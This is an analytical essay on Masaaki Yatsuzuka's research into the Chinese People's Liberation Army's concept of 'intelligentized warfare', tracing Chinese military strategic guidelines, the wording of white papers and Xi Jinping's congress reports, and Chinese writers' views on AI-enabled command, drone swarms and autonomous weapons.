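# Masaaki Yatsuzuka on the Chinese Military's "Intelligentized Warfare"

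## Yatsuzuka's work and the terms of Chinese military strategy

Masaaki Yatsuzuka is a China specialist at the National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), the research institute of Japan's Ministry of Defense. Since 2019 he has written about "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争). The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, uses this term for the kind of war it expects next, with artificial intelligence built into weapons, command and operations. Official Chinese translations use "intelligent warfare". Yatsuzuka studies the idea more as strategy and politics than as engineering, examining where it came from, how firmly the PLA holds it, and what the PLA is doing about it.

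### Career and writings

Yatsuzuka came to the subject from Chinese politics. According to his NIDS profile, *Masaaki Yatsuzuka*, he took two degrees at Keio University, studied in Beijing for a year and worked as a researcher at Japan's consulate general in Hong Kong before joining the institute in 2016. He spent 2018–19 in the defense ministry's policy bureau and 2022–23 as a visiting fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. His earlier papers are about China's maritime militia and China's approach to cybersecurity. NIDS's staff list of August 2026 still places him in the China Division, and also in the policy simulation office.

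Most of his account of intelligentized warfare appears in five publications. The earliest is a short commentary, *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare* (2019), which he finished within four weeks of the white paper's release. A full-length article in Japanese followed in October 2020, on pages 15 to 34 of the institute's journal, *安全保障戦略研究* (2020). The English version came out in *Security & Strategy* (2022) in January 2022 with the subtitle "The Politics on China's Military Strategy", which the 2020 issue had given in English as "Discussion on China's New Military Strategy".

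Between those two versions, in November 2020, NIDS published the *NIDS China Security Report 2021* (2020), with Yatsuzuka as lead author. He wrote the introduction, the second chapter (on cyber strategy) and the conclusions, and co-wrote the fourth chapter, on joining civilian and military technology, with Hiroshi Iwamoto. Yasuhito Fukushima wrote the chapter on space. Rira Momma, then director of the institute's Regional Studies Department, wrote the first chapter, which traces Chinese strategy from Mao Zedong onward and includes the section on intelligentized warfare.

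In October 2022 Yatsuzuka analyzed Xi Jinping's report to the 20th party congress in *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* (2022), published on The Strategist, the Australian institute's website. The most recent of the five is a Japanese commentary, *中国における「軍事の智能化」の現段階* (2025) ("The Present Stage of 'Military Intelligentization' in China"), dated 24 January 2025. The 2024 in its file name must be a mistake, since the commentary covers drone flights up to 31 December 2024.

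### How the PLA states its strategy

Chinese strategy starts from a judgement about the "form of war", the PLA's term for the dominant way armies fight in a given period. The form of war depends mainly on technology. That judgement determines what Chinese texts call the basis of preparations for military struggle, meaning the kind of war the PLA should prepare for. The Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, then sets out its conclusions in a "military strategic guideline".

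M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whom both Yatsuzuka and Momma draw on, told War on the Rocks in an interview that the guideline embodies China's national military strategy, the principles by which the PLA plans, prepares for and fights wars. Yatsuzuka explains that a guideline typically covers operational doctrine, training and the make-up of units, as well as general strategic thinking. The PLA does not publish the guideline, so outsiders study it mainly through white papers, leaders' speeches, military textbooks and the army's newspaper, the PLA Daily.

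In *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, Fravel (2018) counts nine such guidelines in China since 1949. He regards only three of them, those of 1956, 1980 and 1993, as major changes, meaning attempts to fight in a new way. The other six adjusted what was already in place. On this historical record, a new phrase in a Chinese document is more likely to mark an adjustment than a break.

### From people's war to informatized local war

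Under Mao the strategy was people's war. A weaker army would draw a stronger enemy deep into its own territory, wait until the enemy's supplies ran short, and counterattack. Mao set out the underlying principle, "active defense", in 1936, and the Central Military Commission made it the formal guideline in March 1956. Momma points out that the method was bearable in the civil war because the Communists held the countryside, and an invading army could march through farmland without destroying the economy that fed them. Once the party governed all of China, it had cities and a state to protect.

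Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, expected no world war for a long time. In 1985 the Central Military Commission told the PLA to prepare for "local wars under modern conditions," meaning limited conventional conflicts over borders and the sea. Industry was growing along the coast, and a strategy that began by letting the enemy in would have sacrificed what Deng was trying to build. Accounts of this period differ slightly. Yatsuzuka's 2019 commentary gives "People's War under Modern Conditions" as the Deng-era strategy, while Fravel dates the major change to 1980 and Momma marks it with the 1985 phrase. All three describe a shift away from a long war inside China and toward defense at or beyond the border.

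The Gulf War prompted the next change in strategy. In early 1991 a coalition led by the United States quickly defeated Iraq's army with precision weapons and close surveillance of the battlefield. Chinese leaders could see how their own forces would have fared in Iraq's place, but the strategy took nearly two years to change. Fravel, in MIT Political Science's *The (evolving) art of war*, attributes the delay to divisions in the party after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, which the leadership had to settle before it could agree on a strategy. Some officers also maintained that the justice of a war, popular support and the quality of the troops still decided the outcome. The Central Military Commission held its special meeting on strategy on 13 January 1993, according to Lai (2016), in *China's Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy*. Jiang Zemin, then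 the party leader, told the PLA to prepare for local wars under modern and "especially high-technology conditions", as Fravel quotes him in the Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Military Strategy*.

In June 2004, under Hu Jintao, the wording became "local wars under the conditions of informatization" (official English has "informationization"). China had in the meantime drawn lessons from the wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Fravel notes that the guideline was described in Chinese as having been "enriched and improved" that year, which is why he does not count 2004 among the major changes.

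"Informatized" warfare is easiest to understand by comparison with the older term, "mechanized" warfare. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, treats war as made up of matter, energy and information. Masafumi Iida's *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* ("PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs", 2020) summarizes mechanized war as using the first two to kill people and destroy things. Momma classes the high-tech weapons of the Gulf War era as an extension of mechanized warfare. Information made the bombs far more accurate, but their purpose was still to destroy the tank or bridge they hit.

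Chinese strategists drew a different lesson from Kosovo, where, as they understood it, NATO won in 1999 by paralyzing the system that allowed Yugoslavia's forces to operate together. For example, if an air-defense battery has a radar, a launcher and a command post, an attacker can destroy the launcher, or leave it intact but useless by cutting the link between the radar and the command post. Jamming, a cyber attack or a missile strike on a relay station could cut that link. PLA writers took up the term "systems confrontation" for this approach from about the mid-2000s. Their view of which target was decisive had changed, but the contrast between the two wars is a matter of emphasis. NATO also dropped a great many ordinary bombs on Yugoslavia, and the coalition of 1991 also attacked Iraqi communications.

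Informatized warfare is war between networked forces, each trying to control information and disable the other side's systems. The PLA's dictionary of military terms places it on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace, in the electromagnetic spectrum, and in the "cognitive domain", meaning the perceptions and decisions of the people involved. Space matters so much because the networks run through it. According to figures for 2004 that Momma cites, satellites carried 90 percent of military communications in global warfare and supplied 95 percent of reconnaissance information.

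The 2015 defense white paper, issued under Xi Jinping, made "winning informationized local wars" the basic aim. The wording changed only slightly from 2004, but Momma reads a good deal into the change. On her account, a local war "under informatized conditions" was still largely a mechanized war with better intelligence, while an informatized war is mainly a fight over the enemy's information nodes. This seems right as a description of where PLA thinking was heading. She also suggests that the PLA left out the word "local" because cyber attacks spill over borders, but the evidence for this is thinner. The white paper uses "informationized wars" when describing the force China wants to build, but it keeps "local" in the sentence about what to prepare for. If the PLA had given up on keeping its wars local, one would expect that sentence to omit the word. In 2019, Yatsuzuka thought the party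 still needed any conflict to stay local because its hold on power depended on economic growth.

### Reading the wording

Much of this history, like Yatsuzuka's work, depends on small differences in wording. He explains in the 2022 article that the key words of a party report are worth studying but need interpretation, and that one way to interpret them is to look at how the party has used the same language before.

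His treatment of "military-civil fusion", China's policy of joining civilian and military technology, industry and research, is a good example. Yatsuzuka concluded that the policy was continuing without its name, although Xi did not mention it in his 2022 report. He drew on the 2017 report, which used both that phrase and a blander one, "integrated national strategic system and capacity", for much the same thing. Official documents had stopped using the first in 2019, after a backlash abroad, but Xi was still using the second. In the same article, Yatsuzuka takes Xi's remark about using the armed forces in "diversified ways" as a sign of more work for militia and paramilitary police, because the 2013 white paper had used similar language about them. That inference rests on a single word, and he states it more cautiously.

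Yatsuzuka also reads what Chinese officers write for each other. The 2019 commentary cites the PLA Daily and specialist journals such as *National Defense Technology* and *Defense Engineering*. In one of the articles, authors at the PLA's academy for border and coastal defense argue for using AI and unmanned craft in routine patrols of disputed waters. Such articles contain far more detail than any white paper, but they are arguments by individuals, some of whom presumably want funding. Yatsuzuka admits in the commentary that he could not tell how deep the PLA's discussion of intelligentized warfare had gone.

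Other researchers also work this way. In a volume published by CNA, an American research organization, Fravel compared the doctrine in the 1987 and 1999 editions of a Chinese strategy textbook line by line. The American think tank RAND gives the main reason for this approach, which is that the PLA has no recent combat record, so its written concepts are the best available guide to how it would fight. Official sources can be scarce, however, even on a widely watched war. A NIDS chapter on the Russo-Ukrainian War pieces together Chinese views from newspaper commentaries, officers' remarks and researchers' articles, because its author knew of no official PLA document that assessed the conflict as a whole.

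The document that matters most is secret, and the public wording can mislead readers about it, for example by appearing late. According to Momma, the guideline of January 1993 did not appear in official documents until April 1995, so anyone who relied on those documents in 1994 would have missed a strategy already in force. Yatsuzuka faced the same difficulty with the guideline "for a New Era". He noticed the phrase in the PLA Daily and other publications from around January 2019 and inferred that the Central Military Commission might have adopted a new guideline at about that time.

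Chinese strategy can also change while its wording stays the same. "Active defense" has been the official principle since Mao. Under him it meant striking only after the enemy had struck, but by the late 1980s it allowed a first strike in a local war. According to Momma, Deng could not openly discard Mao's vocabulary, so he kept the terms and changed their meaning. Comparing documents for new phrases would miss such a change. Recognizing it requires knowing the arguments behind the phrases, and Yatsuzuka's and Momma's grounding in party history helps them do this.

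Official terms may also describe capabilities that the PLA does not yet have. In 2015, the year the white paper committed the PLA to winning informatized local wars, a textbook from its National Defense University acknowledged that mechanized equipment still made up a relatively large part of the arsenal and that the PLA had only a rudimentary ability to operate through information systems. A close reading of official texts can show what the leadership wants and roughly when it began to want it, but judging whether the troops can do it requires other kinds of evidence.

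In his January 2025 commentary, Yatsuzuka considers leaders' statements alongside procurement contracts, research output, the movement of AI specialists, and the reorganization of the forces responsible for new technology. He attributes the PLA's opacity to one-party rule, a secretive military culture, and the nature of AI itself. Because AI has both civilian and military uses, it is often unclear which a given piece of work is for.

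## How intelligentized warfare became official language

In his January 2025 commentary, Yatsuzuka traces the PLA's interest in intelligentized warfare to the Third Offset Strategy, through which the United States set out in 2016 to gain a lead in AI and other advanced technology. The PLA then began to study "military intelligentization", its program for bringing AI into the armed forces, in earnest. The idea appeared first in Chinese technical journals, then in a speech by Xi Jinping, and by July 2019 in a defense white paper.

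### The American example

In American defense planning, an "offset" is the use of a qualitative advantage, such as better technology, to counter an opponent's greater numbers. 藤井 (Fujii, 2018), in *米国の第 3 のオフセット戦略* ("The US Third Offset Strategy"), dates the third US attempt at an offset to November 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a Defense Innovation Initiative meant to produce it.

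Yatsuzuka's date is therefore about two years too late for the announcement, though it may be about right for the Chinese reaction. Washington had still issued no official document on the strategy when Fujii wrote in July 2018, so Chinese analysts had no single text to respond to. In 2016, *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"*, published in the Jamestown Foundation's newsletter China Brief, reported that PLA scholars were tracking the strategy closely.

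The American strategy helps explain why the PLA took up the subject seriously, but the idea is older. According to Momma's chapter in the *China Security Report 2021*, analysts had forecast the "intelligentization" of informatized warfare since the early years of Hu Jintao's leadership, a decade before Hagel's announcement. They expected it to affect combat and tactics. Later writers at the PLA's National Defense University claimed that AI would have much broader effects, including on military and national strategy.

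In his 2019 commentary, Yatsuzuka makes a broader claim about foreign influence, that China follows trends set by the United States and Russia. His main evidence is a PLA Daily commentary of 1 December 2017 warning that the push toward intelligent warfare was accelerating. It gave two examples, a 2013 robotics roadmap from the US Congressional Robotics Caucus and a 2014 Russian defense ministry plan for military robots. Yatsuzuka adds that Chinese articles on intelligentized warfare often cite the two countries as precedents.

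This is good evidence of how Chinese writers argued for the program, but weaker evidence that they copied it. Both examples concern robots, whereas the Chinese concept also covers command and decision-making. An officer who wants money for new technology also has a reason to describe rivals as ahead. Still, the Chinese military does seem to have believed it was behind. *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm, 2020) found that it thought it was losing to the United States and Russia in AI.

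### From the journals to Xi, 2017

According to Yatsuzuka, the phrase "intelligentized warfare" began to appear in Chinese academic papers and newspapers around 2017. CISTEC, a Japanese center that studies export controls, cites an early example from his 2020 article. Writing in the journal *National Defense Technology* in February 2017, Cai Mingchun and Lü Shoukun set out three stages of development toward intelligentized warfare. In the first stage, up to 2020, the PLA would apply AI mainly to equipment, upgrading existing weapons and adding some new systems, especially decision-making aids.

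A month later, on 8 March 2017, the state news agency Xinhua published remarks by a prominent advocate of the program, Liu Guozhi, director of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission. Liu called faster intelligentization a strategic opportunity for China to "overtake on the bend". The phrase comes from racing, where a driver who cannot catch the leader on the straight may pass on a corner. For the PLA, the corner is a change in military technology that makes the American lead in older weapons matter less. Liu expected AI to fundamentally change how the PLA organizes units, fights, equips itself and generates combat power.

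Yatsuzuka's 2025 commentary dates this remark to the party congress of October 2017, but its footnote cites the March article. March must be right, because Elsa Kania's *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, published in June 2017, already quotes Liu on the military revolution that AI would bring: "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Liu was therefore making the case seven months before Xi endorsed it. Kania also quotes a more conventional view from Major General Wang Kebin, a former head of the PLA's informatization department, who saw intelligentization as the latest phase of an information revolution that had already passed through digitalization and networking.

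In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI that covered command and control, military simulation and defense equipment. In October, according to the official English translation, Xi told the 19th party congress to "speed up development of intelligent military". After this, Yatsuzuka writes, the Chinese debate suddenly became active.

The Chinese text of Xi's report to the 2017 congress contains the phrase 加快军事智能化发展, "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Yatsuzuka quotes the same passage from a Chinese defense newspaper of 19 October 2017, the day after the speech. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025), by a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, mistakenly states that the concept went unmentioned at the congress.

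The mistake probably came from a correct but narrower observation. In a November 2022 article for The Diplomat, Takagi had pointed out that Xi's 2017 targets for 2020 covered mechanization and informatization, and that Xi added intelligentization in 2022. So Xi called for intelligentization in 2017 but set no date for it.

### The modernization targets

Xi did set dates for the PLA's modernization as a whole. Three of the four targets below come from the 2017 report. He stressed the 2027 target at the next congress, in 2022.

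| Date | Target | What Xi left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mechanization "basically achieved", major progress in informatization, a big improvement in strategic capabilities | How much mechanization is enough, and how to measure strategic capabilities |
| 2027, the PLA's centenary | The centenary goals | The goals themselves |
| 2035 | Modernization of national defense and the armed forces "basically completed" | What a modernized force should be able to do |
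| Mid-century | "World-class forces" | Which armed forces set the standard |

The Chinese wording is firmer about the 2020 target than the 2035 one. In Xinhua's report of October 2017, the PLA is to "ensure" (确保) the first but only to "strive" (力争) for the second.

Yatsuzuka takes "world-class forces" to mean a military power on a par with the United States, though Momma notes that Xi's administration has not defined the term concretely. For 2027, Yatsuzuka thinks it reasonable to suppose that Xi wants the PLA to be able to take Taiwan by force, which matches the reported conclusions of US intelligence agencies. Both readings are plausible, but neither comes from the published Chinese targets. Those targets also don't specify a level of AI use by which an outsider could judge whether intelligentization is on schedule.

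### The guideline and white paper of 2019

Other evidence supports Yatsuzuka's inference that the Central Military Commission adopted a new strategic guideline around January 2019. *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'* (Wuthnow and Fravel, 2022) cites two sources that confirm China changed its strategy that year: a senior official in the commission's Joint Staff Department and an article in the journal *China Military Science*.

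His view of the guideline's purpose is less well supported. In 2019 he thought it "seems to be a military strategy with intelligent warfare in mind". Wuthnow and Fravel tested for such a change by checking whether the terms Chinese sources use for the six components of any guideline changed after January 2019. Apart from the strategy's name, they found nothing consistent with a major change. They concluded that the new guideline largely relabeled the one adopted in 2014 and did not require the PLA to transform how it plans to fight. This was unusual, since each of the nine earlier guidelines had made at least a minor change of substance.

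Their method could miss an existing term taking on a new meaning, as "active defense" did. But an order to prepare for a different kind of war has to reach the people who write training plans and design units, so the PLA could hardly carry it out for three years without new terms appearing in its publications.

The July 2019 white paper supports Yatsuzuka better. In the 2015 white paper, the sentence on the form of war is "The form of war is accelerating its evolution to informationization." The equivalent sentence in 2019 begins "War is evolving in form towards informationized warfare" and adds "and intelligent warfare is on the horizon."

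In Chinese, the first part of the sentence is the same in both white papers (战争形态加速向信息化战争演变), and only the clause about intelligentized warfare, 智能化战争初现端倪, is new in 2019. The English versions differ more, so a reader comparing them would think that the drafters had rewritten the whole sentence, and perhaps that the move to informatized war had slowed down. The official English also makes the new clause sound more distant than it is. The Chinese means that the first signs of intelligentized warfare have appeared, and Yatsuzuka translates it that way in the Japanese original of his commentary. Both white papers list "smart" or "intelligent" weapons among current trends, but in 2019 the drafters applied the adjective to war itself.

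Yatsuzuka inferred from this sentence that the PLA had reached "a certain level of consensus to prepare for intelligent warfare". The inference of a consensus is sound, because a white paper states the position of the whole government, and its drafters would hardly have announced a new form of war over the open objections of senior officers. The inference that the consensus extended to preparation is more doubtful. The sentence is a forecast about war in general, in which informatized war still comes first, and it does not commit the PLA to anything. Yatsuzuka had found the debate hard to gauge in 2019, and two years later *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) concluded from a study of Chinese articles that Chinese writers were still debating how the widespread use of AI would change warfare.

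### The 20th party congress

Xi returned to the subject in his October 2022 report to the 20th party congress. Yatsuzuka, writing in The Strategist that week, found the language on drones much more specific than before. Xi called for developing "unmanned intelligentized" combat capabilities, which Yatsuzuka connected with China's considerable efforts to train drone pilots. But Xi asked the PLA only to study the characteristics of informatized and intelligentized warfare and to develop new strategic guidance. Yatsuzuka took this to mean that the military leadership had not yet agreed on an operational doctrine for fighting such a war.

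He may well be right, but the verb "study" is not enough evidence on its own. In the same phrase, Xi told the PLA to study informatized warfare, which it had been preparing for since 2004. If the PLA could have a doctrine for informatized war and still be studying it, the same could be true of intelligentized war. Wuthnow and Fravel, who examined a much wider range of Chinese material, also found no sign of a new way of fighting, which strengthens Yatsuzuka's case.

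In 2017 Xi wanted to "accelerate" military intelligentization. In 2022 he spoke instead of continuing the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization (机械化信息化智能化融合发展). Yatsuzuka called the new wording somewhat more moderate and found it curious that it still included mechanization, which the PLA was supposed to have finished by 2020. He suggested that some in the PLA might be wary of AI and want to consolidate the older programs before moving on, or that the phrase might reflect rivalry over the defense budget.

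He had no direct evidence for either explanation, and they are difficult to separate because a service that depends on ships or tanks has a financial reason to advise caution. The budget explanation does have a precedent. In the 2006 white paper, under Hu Jintao, the government promised to develop mechanization and informatization together, with mechanization as the foundation. Momma writes that this was hard to do because the two competed for money and because organizations and individuals stood to gain or lose. A formula that includes every program lets the leadership avoid saying publicly which one will lose funding.

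Takagi read the same phrase nearly the opposite way. He thought the addition of intelligentization to the standard list showed that the concept had become part of China's defense policy and that Xi was willing to promote it. Yatsuzuka moved some way toward this view in his 2025 commentary. He noted that Xi had referred to intelligentization more often in 2022 than in 2017 and took the increase as a sign of greater emphasis. The two readings are compatible, because intelligentization had a more secure place in the PLA's plans by 2022 than in 2017, but Xi was no longer singling it out for acceleration.

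### How settled is the doctrine?

Mayer argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* made intelligentized warfare the PLA's dominant model of future conflict and marked "a decisive doctrinal turn". The 2020 edition is the National Defense University's textbook for senior officers, not the Academy of Military Science's book of the same title.

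China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* compares the new edition with the 2017 one and lists additions including intelligentization, wartime political work, joint logistics and the People's Armed Police. AI was therefore one of several topics in a general revision. Wuthnow and Fravel would class such a book as authoritative but not definitive, meaning that its writers probably know the official strategy but do not speak for the party or the PLA. Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration, also quotes almost nothing from the book, which makes the claim of a decisive turn hard to check. The textbook is evidence that the PLA was teaching the concept to its future commanders by 2020, but not that they had orders to fight that way.

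Dahm saw more continuity in the ideas. He described intelligentized warfare as an extension of existing Chinese strategy. In his account, AI would help the PLA pursue its existing aims of dominating an opponent's information systems and paralyzing its forces. This agrees with Wuthnow and Fravel's conclusion about the guideline, although Dahm based his on the arguments of Chinese strategists.

By 2023 the subject was routine in the military press. Takagi reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily published that year and found that 132 of them, more than a third, mentioned intelligentization or the military use of AI. But in January 2025, Yatsuzuka described a wide range of Chinese opinion on what AI would do for the PLA. The range ran from Liu Guozhi, who expected AI to transform war, to a February 2022 PLA Daily article that presented it chiefly as a way to make existing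 military activities more efficient. Yatsuzuka suspected that this was partly a difference between people who think about strategy and people who run operations.

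## What Chinese military writers mean by intelligentized warfare

Yatsuzuka takes his definition of intelligentized warfare from Li Minghai, an associate professor at the PLA's National Defense University, who set it out in the PLA Daily in November 2018. Yatsuzuka uses it in his 2019 NIDS commentary and in his introduction to the 2021 NIDS report. Li describes an "integrated" war, based on the Internet of Things, in which armies use intelligent weapons and the methods that go with them on land, at sea, in the air, in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains.

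### Li Minghai's definition

The Internet of Things is a network of physical objects that exchange data without a person passing it on. In war, the objects would be sensors, vehicles and weapons, so a drone that spotted a ship could send the ship's position straight to a missile battery. "Integrated" means forces in all seven domains act together.

"Intelligent weapons" is the loosest part of the definition, because Li does not specify how much a weapon has to decide for itself. The term might cover both a missile that recognizes its target and a vehicle that plans a whole patrol. The English versions pair these weapons with "strategy" in Yatsuzuka's 2019 text and with "operation methods" in the 2021 report. The later wording makes more sense, since a new weapon first requires a way of using it.

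Li's wording closely follows the PLA dictionary's definition of informatized warfare. Both definitions pair a type of weapon with matching methods, base these on a network, and list the same seven domains. Li replaced informatized weapons with intelligent ones and networked information systems with the Internet of Things. A reader would learn little from the two definitions alone about how the two kinds of war differ.

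Li Shijiang and colleagues, at the same university, defined intelligentized warfare more briefly as war that relies mainly on AI. Masafumi Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* presents this definition alongside Li Minghai's. Iida's study is the companion to Yatsuzuka's 2020 article, and the two opened the same issue of the institute's journal.

### The contrast with informatized warfare

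Momma draws the contrast more sharply in the first chapter of the 2021 report.

| | Informatized warfare | Intelligentized warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Mainly physical | Also networks and people's perceptions |
| Decisions | People decide | People and AI decide together |
| Superiority | Control of information | Faster and better perception and decision |
| Battlefield | Land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, electromagnetic spectrum | The same, plus the cognitive domain |

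Intelligentized warfare differs most clearly from informatized warfare in who makes decisions. In informatized warfare, a computer gathers, sorts and sends information, and a commander acts on it. In a January 2020 PLA Daily article cited by Iida, Xu Chunlei and colleagues called such systems external tools of the human brain. They expected a "command brain", in which people and machines make decisions together, to replace these systems. Dong Jianmin wrote in another military newspaper that commanders need this help because information about a battle changes too fast for human senses, and a commander who works through it alone decides too late.

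On the other three points, the two kinds of war overlap more than the table suggests. Momma lists physical targets for informatized warfare but also describes it as a fight over information nodes, often against targets that do not exist in physical space. The dictionary's definition of informatized warfare already includes the cognitive domain. In his chapter of the NIDS report, Yatsuzuka cites Major General Qi Shiquan, who counted psychological dominance as part of information dominance. So PLA writers already wanted to influence the enemy's thinking in informatized warfare. AI mainly changes how many decisions a machine can make or shape, and how quickly.

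### Wang Peng's five features

Major General Wang Peng gave a fuller account in the journal *National Defense Technology* in February 2019. He was vice chief of staff of the Eastern Theater Command, which covers Taiwan and the East China Sea. Momma summarizes his argument as five features of intelligentized warfare.

Wang puts "control of intelligence" (制智权) first. Intelligence here means mental ability, not espionage, and the phrase is modeled on "control of the sea" and "control of the air". The side that has it perceives, understands and decides faster and better than its opponent. It can also degrade the opponent's thinking, for example by interfering with sensors and data. If a command post receives false radar tracks, its commander will base orders on a wrong picture, even though the commander and the post are unharmed.

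Wang extends this to "decapitation", which normally means a surprise raid on the enemy's leader. He writes that in intelligentized warfare the attacker would aim to "control the enemy's thought". AI might speed up the corruption of sensor data, which is a familiar kind of electronic deception, but controlling thought is closer to a slogan until somebody explains how it would work.

The second feature is autonomous weapons, which would scout, move, attack and defend based on their own assessment of the target and surroundings. Many Chinese writers expect them to fight in swarms. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned company, showed 67 drones flying as a swarm at the Zhuhai air show in 2016. In 2017 it flew 119 small fixed-wing drones, which took off by catapult, flew in formation, split up to cover several targets and regrouped. Both tests demonstrated coordinated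 flight, but a swarm in combat would also have to cope with jamming and gunfire. According to a PLA Daily article that Iida summarizes, a swarm can cost less than the air-to-ground missiles it replaces, can finish its task after losing some drones, and is hard to stop because it is spread out.

The third feature is the merging of domains, in which forces on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere make up for each other's weaknesses. The PLA already wanted much of this for informatized warfare.

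Wang expects the fighting itself to be unmanned, but under human control, which can take three forms:

- People control the weapon completely.
- The weapon normally operates by itself, and people take over when necessary.
- People program the permitted actions and targets in advance, and the weapon acts freely within those limits.

These correspond roughly to what English-language writers call having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. In the last arrangement, people still exercise judgement, but only before the mission. They may discover a mistake in the limits only after the weapon has acted on it.

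The fifth feature is AI support for commanders. Wang says AI is useful here because it can process large amounts of data quickly, does not tire or forget, and is not affected by moods.

Control of intelligence is in tension with human control. If the advantage comes from deciding faster than people can, an officer who stops to check the machine loses some of that advantage. Wang's list leaves open which should take priority.

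### How far up the chain of command

Iida describes an April 2019 proposal by Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science to divide decisions between humans and AI by level. They argue that AI should have the authority to choose targets and permit attacks in air defense, missile defense and network defense, where people react too slowly. Humans should keep direct command if the situation is politically sensitive or unusually complex. At the campaign level, commanders could give AI part of the work of planning operations and allocating resources. Humans should make strategic decisions even if AI improves rapidly, including when to start and stop fighting and when to use weapons that could kill on a large scale.

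Momma cites Pang Hongliang, an associate professor at the National Defense University, as an example of a writer who expects AI to reach further, into military and national strategy. This view can be partly reconciled with Yuan's, since AI could influence a strategic decision while a person still made it.

Li Minghai goes further than both of them. He describes a "cloud brain" that would link and coordinate scattered units and reconfigure its network after a cyber attack. He thinks neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern AI, could make strategic decisions without human involvement if they advance far enough.

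Iida found that most writers still wanted people to have the final say at the higher levels, but he saw no consensus on how to divide the work between people and machines. He lists three competing Chinese terms for decisions they make jointly. The party presumably has its own reason for caution, since its control of the army depends on the Central Military Commission giving the orders.

### Winning by better algorithms

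Li Minghai calls the contest between the two sides' software the "algorithm game" (算法博弈). An algorithm is the procedure a program uses to turn data into a prediction or a plan. According to Brent Eastwood's *A Smarter Battlefield?*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, Li argued in January 2019 that the side with better algorithms can foresee how a battle will develop, choose the best way to fight it, and so achieve "winning before the war". Li expected quantum computers to help by producing new plans as fast as the enemy changed its own. Li Fenglei, of the missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, also thought that better algorithms would decide who won once machines had replaced soldiers at the front.

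The idea is most convincing for narrow tasks. If an air-defense battery has ten missiles and faces forty drones, only eight of which carry explosives, software that can pick out those eight lets the battery aim at them first. Predicting a whole war is much harder because the enemy adapts and hides. It may also plant false data, as Wang Peng recommends doing to China's opponents. Iida cites several writers in the PLA Daily who warn that an algorithm built for one set of conditions may perform badly in unexpected ones or be misled by false information.

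### A timetable to 2045

Cai Mingchun and Lü Shoukun's three-stage timetable from February 2017 gives dates for some of these ideas. 渡部 (Watanabe, 2025), in *中国のAI 軍事革命（智能化戦争への挑戦）* ("China's AI Military Revolution"), reproduces it from Yatsuzuka's 2020 article.

In the first stage, up to 2020, the PLA would upgrade equipment, automate command, and make conventional weapons more precise and much less dependent on people. By 2030, highly autonomous unmanned systems would fight alongside each other and crewed systems, and the form of war would gradually change. By 2045, AI would help manage the entire government's resources, and forces in every domain would be able to combine quickly.

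Two authors proposed this in a journal eight months before Xi announced his targets for 2035 and mid-century, so it should not be read as the PLA's plan for meeting them.

The predictions for the first stage came only partly true. The 119-drone flight took place in 2017, and the PLA displayed various unmanned systems at the October 2019 National Day parade. But in October 2020 the Taiwanese scholar 謝游麟 (Hsieh Yu-lin) judged in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* ("The PLA's Understanding of Intelligentized Warfare and Its Implications") that the PLA was still observing, exploring and testing. Iida saw no new units or weapons deployments designed for intelligentized warfare. Watanabe thought the PLA was still in the first stage at the beginning of 2025 and would struggle to complete the second by 2030.

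Watanabe's verdict implies a delay of more than four years, but the first stage is defined too vaguely to measure the delay exactly, because almost any army that fits AI to existing weapons has begun it. The expected fall in dependence on people is a more demanding test, but Cai and Lü did not quantify it.

### A new kind of war or a more efficient one

In 2025, Yatsuzuka described Chinese opinion as ranging from seeing AI as a "game changer" to seeing it as an "enabler" of existing tasks. His example of the second view, the PLA Daily article of February 2022, defines military intelligentization very broadly, to cover AI, cloud computing, big data, new materials and 3D printing. On this view, software that predicts when a truck engine will fail counts as intelligentization, even if it doesn't change how the army fights.

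Iida describes a related dispute over whether intelligentized warfare breaks with informatized warfare or grows out of it. Li Shijiang and colleagues compare AI to gunpowder and the steam engine, which made older armies obsolete. Wang Li, at a research academy of CETC, sees intelligentization as a development of informatization. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the PLA's infantry college, call intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a position in between, arguing that AI is a kind of information technology but might still transform war as nuclear weapons did, depending on how it develops. Iida found nobody who thought AI would matter little.

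Yatsuzuka's suspicion of a gap between strategists and operators has some support. Iida notes that another Japanese scholar, Ryo Asano, found in March 2020 that theorists were bold and practitioners more cautious. Iida points instead to writers' differing expectations of AI. Those who think it will soon equal or surpass human intelligence expect a new kind of war, while those who think it will remain an aid to humans expect war to stay much the same.

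Wang Peng does not fit Yatsuzuka's explanation well, because he wrote about controlling the enemy's thoughts even though he was a senior staff officer in an operational command. Iida's explanation can account for him more easily, but it is hard to test without knowing how fast each writer expected AI to improve.

### Disputes short of war at sea

Yatsuzuka gives a much less futuristic example. He argued in 2019 that the PLA emphasizes deterrence and controlling escalation because the party wants to protect economic growth by keeping any conflict local. At sea, the coast guard and the maritime militia, a force of civilian sailors and fishermen organized for military tasks, can assert China's claims and intimidate rivals without the navy opening fire.

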